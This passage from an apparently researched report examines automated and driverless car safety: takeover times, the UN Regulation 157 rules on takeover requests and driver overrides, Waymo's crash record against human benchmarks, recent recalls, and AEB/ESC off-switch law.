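The loss may also be smaller than the lost mileage suggests. The automation now legal works mainly on motorways, so its users still get practice in towns and on country roads. Drivers also probably learn little about emergencies from following other cars in a traffic jam.

### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car, and drivers may respond less urgently in a simulator. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. Liang and colleagues describe 1,143 takeovers from four companies' tests of automated cars in California, with company averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The test drivers' job was to supervise the car, so an owner watching a film would probably be slower.

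Road experiments have a different weakness, which is that they mostly cover takeovers in which little can go wrong, because researchers can't put volunteers on a collision course with real traffic. Rydström and colleagues, for example, chose situations that were not critical. Such studies are good evidence of how people resume control when they have time, but researchers still have to study urgent takeovers in simulators or on test tracks.

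Participants in both kinds of study also know that a takeover is likely. Schnebelen and colleagues' drivers had practised the procedure minutes before the emergency and had read for only six minutes. The reading task stopped automatically 2 seconds before the takeover request. On a long commute, drivers may be drowsy or absorbed in a film, with no recent reminder that they might have to take over.

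Data from ordinary owners may remain scarce for some time. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, some carmakers have recently paused their conditional automation because of low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which it works.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. After issuing a takeover request, the car must keep driving while it waits, and it must escalate the request within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin stopping at once.

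Most experiments give drivers less than 10 seconds to take back control. Many use 7 seconds, while Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10, according to Liang and colleagues' review, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026). The researchers they reviewed had recommended time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds, which left an average of 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in eight of the 11 studies listed in the preprint, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those studies can't show whether drivers would have benefited from even more time.

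The older drivers who had been reading are a useful test of the 10 seconds. They took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a lognormal distribution is a reasonable approximation. It implies one in 20 of these drivers would need at least 7.8 seconds. The table compares such a driver with the group's average, in a car travelling at 130 km/h.

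| | Average driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| First conscious input | 4.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Distance travelled by then | 156 m | 281 m |
| Time left before the car may start to stop | 5.7 s | 2.2 s |

About half the group would not yet have acted at 4 seconds, when the car has to escalate its request. Just over 1% would still not have acted at 10 seconds.

Drivers also need time after their first input to complete a manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 4 seconds was the shortest interval that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. Adding this to the time before the first input gives 8.3 seconds for the average driver and 11.8 seconds for the slow one. A fixed allowance of 10 seconds would be enough for the average driver in this group but too short for the slow one. These drivers were not in an urgent situation, so some of the slow ones may have taken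 their time. However, they were taking part in an experiment and could expect a request to take over.

The slow driver would be safer if the problem were known in advance, as the car's motorway exit is. The request must then come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m during the 10 seconds allowed for a response and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 524 m before the exit. The slow driver acts after 281 m, with 243 m left, or 6.7 seconds at the same speed.

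For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. If it detects the problem 300 m ahead at 130 km/h, the slow driver makes a first input about half a second before the car reaches it. The car must therefore be able to cope until the driver is ready, by slowing down or by braking hard if a collision becomes imminent.

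The UN rules also include measures to prevent very slow takeovers. The car's own screens must stop showing entertainment when a takeover request begins, but this doesn't help a driver who is holding a phone. The car must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected two of them in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning, then issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go about 45 seconds without a takeover request, and at 130 km/h the car would travel 1.6 km in that time.

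When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive before switching the automation off, for example by checking that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead. This guards against handing control to someone who is still looking at a screen. The check would not have helped the drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment who looked ahead, saw the stationary car and steered into the car beside them.

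## Driverless cars compared with average and expert drivers

Waymo's driverless cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, and a study by outside researchers supports a reduction of that size. It is less certain whether they would outperform an expert in an emergency, because nobody has measured experts' crash rates over enough miles. On race tracks, automated cars are still a few seconds slower than the best humans. Driverless cars also make some mistakes that a careful person would rarely make, such as entering a freeway lane closed off with cones.

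### Waymo's crash record

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to help, so its crash record comes close to measuring the automated system alone. Waymo, a ride-hailing company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest such record. Its cars can request advice from remote workers, so the results include a little human help.

Waymo publishes its mileage and crash data on a regularly updated website. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

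| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. The published numbers imply that Waymo's cars were in about three, where human drivers would have been in 58. Three crashes would be consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. The figure for all injuries is more precise because it is based on more crashes, about 183 where human drivers would have been in 1,024. The same method gives a range of 79% to 85% for that reduction.

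The reduction in injury crashes has changed little as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises an early comparison by Waymo researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A June update from Waymo (2026) covers Atlanta for the first time and reports 86% fewer injury crashes there over 5.4 million miles. This is some evidence that the software can cope with a new city once the company has prepared for it.

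### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's analysts start with police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then divide each county into small areas and give most weight to the areas where Waymo drives most:

expected crashes = sum over all areas of (Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

The crash reduction is how far Waymo's actual crashes fall below this expected number. The weighting matters because human crash rates differ between places. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be too low for one city or too high for the other.

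The analysts also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with "one crash in 200 miles". Critics can easily make this mistake with national statistics, which usually list crashes. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

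Raw counts of driverless crashes are also misleading because operators have had to report even trivial contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

### Which crashes become rarer

The reduction varies by type of crash. This table shows the main types of injury crash in Waymo's data to June 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
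|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of the injury crashes avoided were at junctions. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, sorted crashes into eleven types and also found the largest reduction at junctions, according to Jang.

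The result for pedestrians is far better than the 9% that PARTS found for pedestrian AEB. The two figures come from different roads and methods, but the systems also work differently. AEB usually brakes only when a collision is imminent, while a driverless car controls its speed all the time and can slow down near parked vans before anyone steps out. Experienced drivers get much of their advantage in the same way.

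Rear-end crashes showed the least improvement, probably because the driverless car could seldom have prevented them. Jang studied federal crash reports from every US operator for 2021 to 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two were equally common.

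Applying those ratios to Waymo's figures gives rough estimates for each type of rear-end crash. Human drivers would have run into the vehicle ahead about 85 times, while Waymo's cars did so about 10 times, a reduction of nearly 90%. Human drivers would also have been hit from behind about 85 times, and Waymo's cars were hit about 78 times, only slightly fewer. If Waymo's cars often braked sharply for no reason, we would expect them to be hit from behind more often than human drivers.

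Driverless cars are also much more likely than human-driven ones to be standing still at the moment of impact. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, Jang found this in 65% of cases for driverless cars, compared with 6% for human drivers. Some of the driverless cars may have stopped in time to avoid making matters worse and others somewhere awkward, but the records don't distinguish between these cases.

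### An outside count

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own comparison, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). They took the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and crashes off public roads, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

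Only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles:

crash rate = 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 per million miles

If crashes happen independently, a count of 64 has a 95% confidence interval of 49 to 82, or 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles. IIHS puts the driverless rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years, which implies a human rate of about 4.0. Compared with that human rate, the interval represents a reduction of 59% to 75%. The human rate is based on 222 billion miles, so it adds almost no sampling uncertainty.

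The researchers found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction for all reportable crashes was smaller, at 68%. This may be partly because many drivers don't report minor collisions that they should, to avoid a higher insurance premium, whereas the researchers counted every Waymo crash that met their standard. That would make 68% an underestimate.

The results by city are less consistent. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so the smaller reduction there must be mostly due to minor crashes. People in San Francisco may rarely report those to the police, which would make the human benchmark too low. The cars may also have more minor collisions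 on crowded streets.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has a commercial interest in these results, and it supplies the mileage for both studies. Still, operators must report crashes to the US regulator, and anyone can download the reports and repeat the analysis. The mileage is harder to check, but Waymo would have to overstate it more than fivefold for an 82% reduction to disappear.

The operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes, and they seem to play down the automated car's role. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 cases where the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, the model identified it as such only seven times. This problem mostly doesn't affect Waymo's main figures, which use separate entries for injuries and airbags. The count of serious injuries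 also depends on obtaining police reports, and there are so few cases that three more serious crashes would reduce the 95% to 90%.

Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes involving human drivers. Waymo allows for this by raising the human benchmark for injuries, which makes its cars look better. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The airbag figures, which use no such correction, also show an 82% reduction.

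Empty cars may be a bigger problem for the comparison, because they have fewer people to hurt. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data happened with no passenger on board. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those with a passenger and 14% of those without. If all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers and the same pattern held, the company would have had about 285 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the reduction to 59%. This estimate is rough and pessimistic, and it still leaves a large advantage. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag figures are again the better guide.

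Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, with better brakes and protection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Modern equipment therefore explains little of the difference, though the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

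The comparison covers only the conditions in which the cars drive. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the published rates leave out freeways, where the cars have driven much less. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's customers travel at night more than other people do, the benchmark underestimates how often human drivers would crash on the same trips, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

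Nobody can yet say whether driverless cars reduce deaths. If human drivers on these streets had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, we would expect 2.7 in 271 million miles, and driverless cars that were no safer than people would still have a 7% chance of having none. Even with no fatal crashes, it would take about 370 million miles for the 95% confidence interval to exclude the human rate. Serious injuries are more common and give a useful early indication, but deaths and serious injuries might not fall by the same proportion.

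### Other operators

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the crash rates of other US operators are unknown. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, 10 by Zoox and 10 by other companies, but without the mileage these counts don't show whether a company's record is good or bad.

Some early data come from San Francisco, where regulators collected mileage from pilot services. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. But Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million, and the crash counts included minor contacts.

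Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang included. Driverless cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, even with Waymo left out, though that sample was small. The method shows that several companies' cars crash in different ways from human drivers, but it can't show that they crash less often.

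### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

All of these benchmarks include people who were drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. A skilled driver who avoids all three should do much better than average, so beating the average driver doesn't prove that a machine would beat an expert.

In a stricter test, Waymo compares how well its software and a modelled driver avoid collisions. The modelled driver is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), meaning sober and already watching the hazard when it develops. This rules out the glance away from the road that preceded many of the crashes in Markkula and colleagues' recordings. Waymo can't turn the model into a crash rate, because no real person is always so attentive and nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

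To match Waymo's record, such drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average. If inattention and impairment caused half of all injury crashes, and attentive drivers avoided every one of those, they would have had 512 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had 183, which is 64% fewer. In practice attentive drivers could not avoid them all, because they can still be hit by someone who is looking at a phone.

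Data on real expert drivers don't help with this comparison. The club racing drivers that Williams and O'Neill studied had bad road records, so they are a poor model of careful driving. Police and test drivers might have much better records, but no study has followed enough of them to find out.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the software replacing one of the human drivers. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. This is unsurprising, since a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights would not create many of these situations. The software avoided 82% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

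The second result is closer to the kind of emergency in which a driver might want to override a machine. However, the sample included only crashes that a human had failed to avoid. An alert expert would have avoided some of them too, so the machine's advantage over an expert must be less than 82 percentage points. Some of the remaining 18% may have been impossible for anyone to avoid.

### The UN's "competent and careful" driver

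Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers conditional automation, an automated car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it.

An annex offers two models as guidance, one of which describes a driver who only brakes. When another car starts to cut in, this driver notices once that car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

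The main text contains a separate formula for cut-ins, which the automated car must satisfy:

TTC > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC is the time to collision when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, and v is the difference in speed. The automated car must avoid the crash if TTC is longer than the sum of the two terms. The first term is the TTC needed if the car brakes at 6 m/s² immediately, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react. The requirement applies only if the other car keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

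If an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and another car cuts in front of it at 60 km/h, the speed difference is 11.1 m/s. The formula then gives 0.93 + 0.35 = 1.28 seconds, or a gap of 14.2 m. If the gap is any longer, the automated car has to avoid the collision.

For comparison, if the careful driver begins to judge the risk 0.72 seconds before the wheel reaches that point, braking starts 0.43 seconds after the wheel reaches it. Allowing for the time the brakes take to build up force, this driver needs a gap of 16.1 m. The table repeats the calculation for other differences in speed.

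| Difference in speed | Shortest TTC under the formula | Gap for the automated car | Gap for the modelled driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m | 6.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m | 16.1 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29.0 m | 30.3 m |

The rule requires the automated car to cope with a slightly shorter gap than the modelled driver could. The car's advantage comes from a shorter delay, but it shrinks as the difference in speed grows, because the rule's formula assumes weaker braking than the driver model does. When the difference exceeds about 78 km/h, the modelled driver could cope with a shorter gap than the rule requires of the car.

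Judging by NHTSA's foam-car experiment, the UN's model driver brakes better in an emergency than most real drivers. A racing driver might do better than the model. If an expert's braking reached full strength in 0.38 seconds, the time racing drivers took to press the pedal at Mallory Park, the gap needed at a speed difference of 40 km/h would fall from 16.1 m to 15.0 m. That is still longer than the 14.2 m the rule allows the machine. However, the model ignores steering, and an expert might also swerve.

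Regulation 157 sets a minimum, so a good system may do much better. The UN expects automated cars to prevent some crashes that its modelled driver could not. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft global regulation that applies the same idea to automated driving systems in general. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these systems must perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would have to support this with a structured safety argument and report serious incidents once the cars were on the road.

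### Races between machines and humans

A race track offers a more direct test against experts. Machines first beat champions in simulation, where a program can train for as long as its developers like without wrecking a car. In 2021, Sony's program Gran Turismo Sophy won races against some of the best human players of the driving game *Gran Turismo*. But in *What makes a good driver on public roads and race tracks?*, Doubek, Salzmann and de Winter (2021) noted that real automated cars had not yet matched human lap times.

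By September 2026, automated racing cars were only a few seconds slower than human drivers, according to Maher (2026) in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*. A few years earlier, they could barely complete a lap. In June, an automated car set a lap record for driverless vehicles at Germany's Nürburgring (Kalmowitz, 2026, *I Am Unmoved By The Autonomous Nürburgring Lap Record*).

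A gap of a few seconds per lap, though large in racing, reflects a small difference in car control. If a professional laps in 90 seconds and the driverless car in 93, the driverless car's average speed is about 3% lower. Sideways force in a corner grows with the square of speed, so the driverless car would use about 6% less of the available grip. In the Mallory Park simulator, the ordinary drivers' best laps were 6% slower than the racing drivers'. On these assumed lap times, the driverless car would fall about halfway between the two groups, though the cars and tracks were different.

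Racing against other cars is harder, because the software has to predict what they will do. Five driverless cars raced at Imola in Italy in September 2026. Euronews' *Can AI race like a human?* (2026) calls it Europe's first race of its kind. The Kinetiz team won, according to the organisers' press release, *Europas erstes autonomes Rennen mit fünf Fahrzeugen* (A2RL, 2026). *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros* (Martins, 2026) reports that two cars collided at high speed and only two of the five were left at the end. One race is not enough to estimate a crash rate, and human racing drivers collide too.

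These results have limited relevance to ordinary roads. Doubek and colleagues interviewed 30 driving instructors, engineers and racing drivers, who described good driving as reaching the car's limit on a track but staying away from it on a road. A road car driven that way has little need for the last few per cent of its grip unless something goes wrong. If it has to swerve on a wet road, a top racing driver may still control it better than current automation, but no published experiment has compared the two in the same sudden emergency on a real road or track.

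### Mistakes that people rarely make

Doubek and colleagues suggest that automated cars are excellent at perceiving their surroundings but may have trouble predicting what will happen. Many of the errors that have led to recalls involve a failure to predict what will happen or to understand what a scene means, as when a car detects traffic cones or a bus but responds wrongly.

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove past while the lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street as the car moved off.

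Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles the next month. Most of the incidents happened after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replies that it has not received a citation over a school bus since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and we can't tell which is worse from 25 violations without a rate per mile for both. But a person who has already stopped for the bus would rarely drive on with a child in the road.

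Closed freeway lanes caused a second set of problems. Waymo's cars entered them eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November the company changed its software to keep the cars away from such lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. In another incident, a car used the hard shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

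California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides there in a year. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. It is still working on a permanent fix.

The company recalled the same fleet on the same day over how its cars handle hand signals from police. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) attributes the recall to a crash in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at a junction and collided after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would probably have remembered that the officer was there. Waymo had finished updating the software two weeks before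 it filed the recall.

Most of these errors barely affect the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, and the benchmark excludes freeways. A low crash rate is therefore compatible with a serious hazard to road workers that has not yet hurt anyone. Before the ban, freeway driving was available in only five of Waymo's 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so there had been fairly little opportunity for such a crash.

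Cars that run similar software can also make the same errors. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will usually get it right, but on 9 November three Waymo cars made the same mistake. A good update can correct the whole fleet within days, which no training course could do for human drivers. However, the first update does not always work, as the cases involving school buses and cones show.

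In the closed lanes and at the school buses, the car had several seconds or more to decide, and its fast reactions did not help. An ordinary attentive person in the driver's seat could probably have prevented many of these errors. That is much less likely at junctions, where Waymo's cars have the greatest advantage and a driver may have only a second or two to act. It is unclear whether a person would have had time to prevent the crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, which two federal agencies are still investigating.

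## What laws and designs let a driver override

How much a driver can override depends on the system. Drivers cannot override ABS during a stop, but they can switch ESC off in many cars. US rules will forbid a separate off switch for AEB in nearly all new cars from September 2029. Under UN rules for conditional automation, a driver can take control by steering or braking, but the car may ignore an input that would cause a collision. In a car without a steering wheel, passengers can do little more than request a stop.

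### The Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that covers most of Europe and many other countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Systems that brake or steer by themselves seemed to conflict with this requirement, because the car could act against the driver's wishes.

An amendment that took effect in 2016 resolved the conflict. A system that influences how a vehicle drives complies with the convention if it meets UN technical rules or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore doesn't require an override for a system that meets the UN rules, although people often describe the amendment as a general right to override. The technical rules for each system mostly determine what a driver can do in an emergency.

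Under another amendment, in force since July 2022, an automated driving system satisfies the requirement for a driver if it complies with the technical rules and traffic laws of the country it is in. The exemption applies only within that country, so a driverless car could be legal in one country and illegal in another.

The United States never joined the 1968 convention. It belongs to a 1949 treaty that also requires a driver, but NHTSA writes its own vehicle standards.

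### Off switches for ABS and ESC

Cars normally have no off switch for ABS, and pressing the brake pedal harder doesn't override it. UN brake rules make an exception for off-road lorries, as long as ABS comes back on the next time the driver switches on the ignition. Some motorcycles built for rough tracks also let the rider turn ABS off. These exceptions fit the test-track evidence, in which locked wheels stopped a vehicle sooner on loose gravel but hardly ever on paved roads.

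US and UN rules allow an ESC off switch, which helps drivers stuck in deep snow or sand. Snow chains or a small spare wheel can also interfere with the system, and some owners want to slide the car on a race track.

The rules require a warning light to show when ESC is off. They also require ESC to come back on each time the driver starts the car, with a few exceptions, such as when a four-wheel-drive vehicle is in its low gear range. A rally driver can therefore turn ESC off for a gravel track, and if he forgets to turn it back on, it will normally come back on the next time he starts the car. On some models the switch only lets the car slide further before ESC intervenes, so ESC still acts in a large slide.

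### AEB and the exception for police cars

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, is stricter. It requires all new cars and other light vehicles to have AEB that works at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 10 to 73 km/h for pedestrians. Carmakers may not install a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

The standard lets AEB switch off automatically in some situations. It also lets AEB be turned off by a control with another main purpose, such as a towing mode in a car whose AEB can't work safely with a trailer. Carmakers petitioned for a manual off switch and for changes to the provision on automatic switch-off. NHTSA (2024) refused both requests, saying the rule already dealt with their concerns.

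Police vehicles are an exception and may have an AEB off switch. Officers sometimes push the rear corner of a fleeing car to spin it to a stop, or shove a broken-down vehicle out of a traffic lane, and AEB could treat either maneuver as an imminent crash. The exception is based on the vehicle's work, and the standard makes no similar exception for skilled drivers, such as racing drivers in their own cars.

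The ban on the switch doesn't cover overriding a single intervention. NHTSA lets carmakers choose when and how hard the car brakes, as long as it doesn't touch the target in the tests. So they can presumably keep designs in which steering sharply or pressing the accelerator hard cancels the braking.

EU law requires that drivers be able to override automatic emergency braking (AEB) and emergency lane keeping, which steers a car back when it is about to leave the road or its lane. Carmakers may include an off switch, but drivers must have to perform a sequence of actions to use it, and it may turn off only one system at a time. The system must come back on when the driver next starts the car. The EU and US rules on the switch differ, but both make it easier to override a single intervention than to keep AEB off permanently.

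The US ban has not yet taken effect. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones have another year, so in 2026 they can still sell new cars with an AEB off switch. The AEB requirements could still change before 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main US trade group, challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and NHTSA is loosening its rules more generally. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's overview, counts 14 final rules published on 3 June 2026 to remove obsolete text from the vehicle standards.

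The ban may not add much to AEB's total benefit, since the system was already on in 93% of cars observed at dealerships in 2023. It would mostly affect the few drivers who now turn AEB off.

### Regulation 157, one control at a time

UN Regulation 157 has the most detailed provisions for conditional automation. Its introduction states that the driver can override the system at any time, but later clauses set conditions. This table lists the main conditions in the 2023 text.

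| What the driver does | What the car does | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the off control | Switches the automation off, if the driver is in control of the steering | 6.2.4 |
| Steers firmly while holding the wheel | Follows the driver and switches the automation off | 6.3.1, 6.2.5.1 |
| Brakes harder than the car | Brakes as hard as the driver asks | 6.3.2 |
| Presses the accelerator | May speed up, but must still meet the regulation's safety requirements | 6.3.3 |
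| Signals a turn or lane change | Issues a takeover request | 6.3.5 |
| Makes an input that would cause an imminent collision | May weaken or ignore the input | 6.3.6 |
| Tries to switch off during an emergency manoeuvre | May wait until the danger has passed | 6.2.5.3 |

The steering input has to exceed a threshold of both force and duration, so that a driver who bumps the wheel with a knee doesn't take control by accident. The 111 crashes that followed accidental deactivation of Tesla's Autopilot steering show why regulators want such a threshold. The threshold must also vary with the driver's attention, which the car judges from signs such as gaze direction. Requiring less force from an attentive driver would make sense, but the clause leaves the values to the manufacturer, who has to justify them to the approval testers.

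A threshold also hinders a driver who is right to override. If it added 0.3 seconds to a deliberate swerve, a car at 130 km/h would travel another 11 m before it began to respond. A skilled driver would lose some of the advantage of having already seen the hazard and chosen an escape route.

Braking is simpler, because the car follows whichever braking input is harder, the driver's or the system's. Suppose the car is slowing at 4 m/s² after an unanswered takeover request. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² cuts the braking distance at 100 km/h from 96 m to 48 m. If the driver presses only hard enough for 2 m/s², the car still slows at 4 m/s².

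If a driver brakes without holding the wheel, the automation stays on, and the car keeps steering and issues a takeover request. This is sensible in an emergency because a driver can press the brake sooner than they can put down a tablet and take the wheel.

Drivers have less power to override the car with the accelerator than with the brake. A driver might see in the mirror that a lorry is about to hit the car from behind, and accelerate to get away. The regulation lets the car allow this only if the car would still meet the regulation's other requirements, such as those on avoiding collisions. This rule could occasionally prevent an expert from making a good escape, but it also guards against drivers pressing the accelerator when they mean to brake.

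### When the car may refuse

Clause 6.3.6 lets the car reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input when that input creates an imminent risk of collision. The regulation defines the risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid the collision.

In Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, most of the drivers who crashed had swerved into a faster car in the next lane. There was enough time to stop, so a car that resisted the steering and braked in its own lane could have prevented many of those crashes.

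However, the clause allows this protection but doesn't require it, and the car can only react to what it detects. A car that can't change lanes by itself has to monitor the adjacent lanes ahead of and beside it, but not behind it. It might therefore let the driver swerve in front of a fast car a few metres back. Cars that change lanes automatically must also monitor traffic approaching from behind.

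The car might also wrongly block a swerve that would have saved the driver, for example if its sensors mistook spray for a vehicle. The clause sets no limit on how often this may happen, though the manufacturer must show the approval authority that the system as a whole is free of unreasonable risk.

Clause 6.2.5.3 lets the car delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 77 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s², so the risk from a stationary obstacle becomes imminent about 2.8 seconds before impact. If a startled driver presses the off control after that, the car can keep braking until the danger has passed.

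The driver may still have some control during the delay, because the regulation distinguishes between switching the system off and overriding it while it is active. The driver can brake harder, and can also steer past the obstacle unless the system assesses that the swerve would itself cause a crash.

AEB and ESC must stay on after the automation switches off, so the driver never gets back a completely unassisted car. Some steering support may also fade out while the driver gets used to the wheel. But the car must not switch automatically to lane-centring mode, which could leave drivers unsure whether they or the car was steering. If a severe fault, such as the failure of an electronic control unit or the brakes, makes the normal rules unworkable, manufacturers can choose another way to handle an override, and the testers assess whether it is safe.

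### Partial automation under Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", a category that includes partial automation. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems support drivers without replacing them. Drivers therefore remain responsible and can override the systems by steering, braking or accelerating.

UN Regulation 79, which sets general steering rules, limits the force a driver needs to override lane centring to 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. So the rules for partial automation mainly prevent overriding from being too hard, while Regulation 157 also tries to prevent it from being too easy. The difference makes sense if supervising drivers are watching the road, but if they are looking at a phone, a light touch on the wheel may be accidental at Level 2 as well.

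### The automated-driving rules of June 2026

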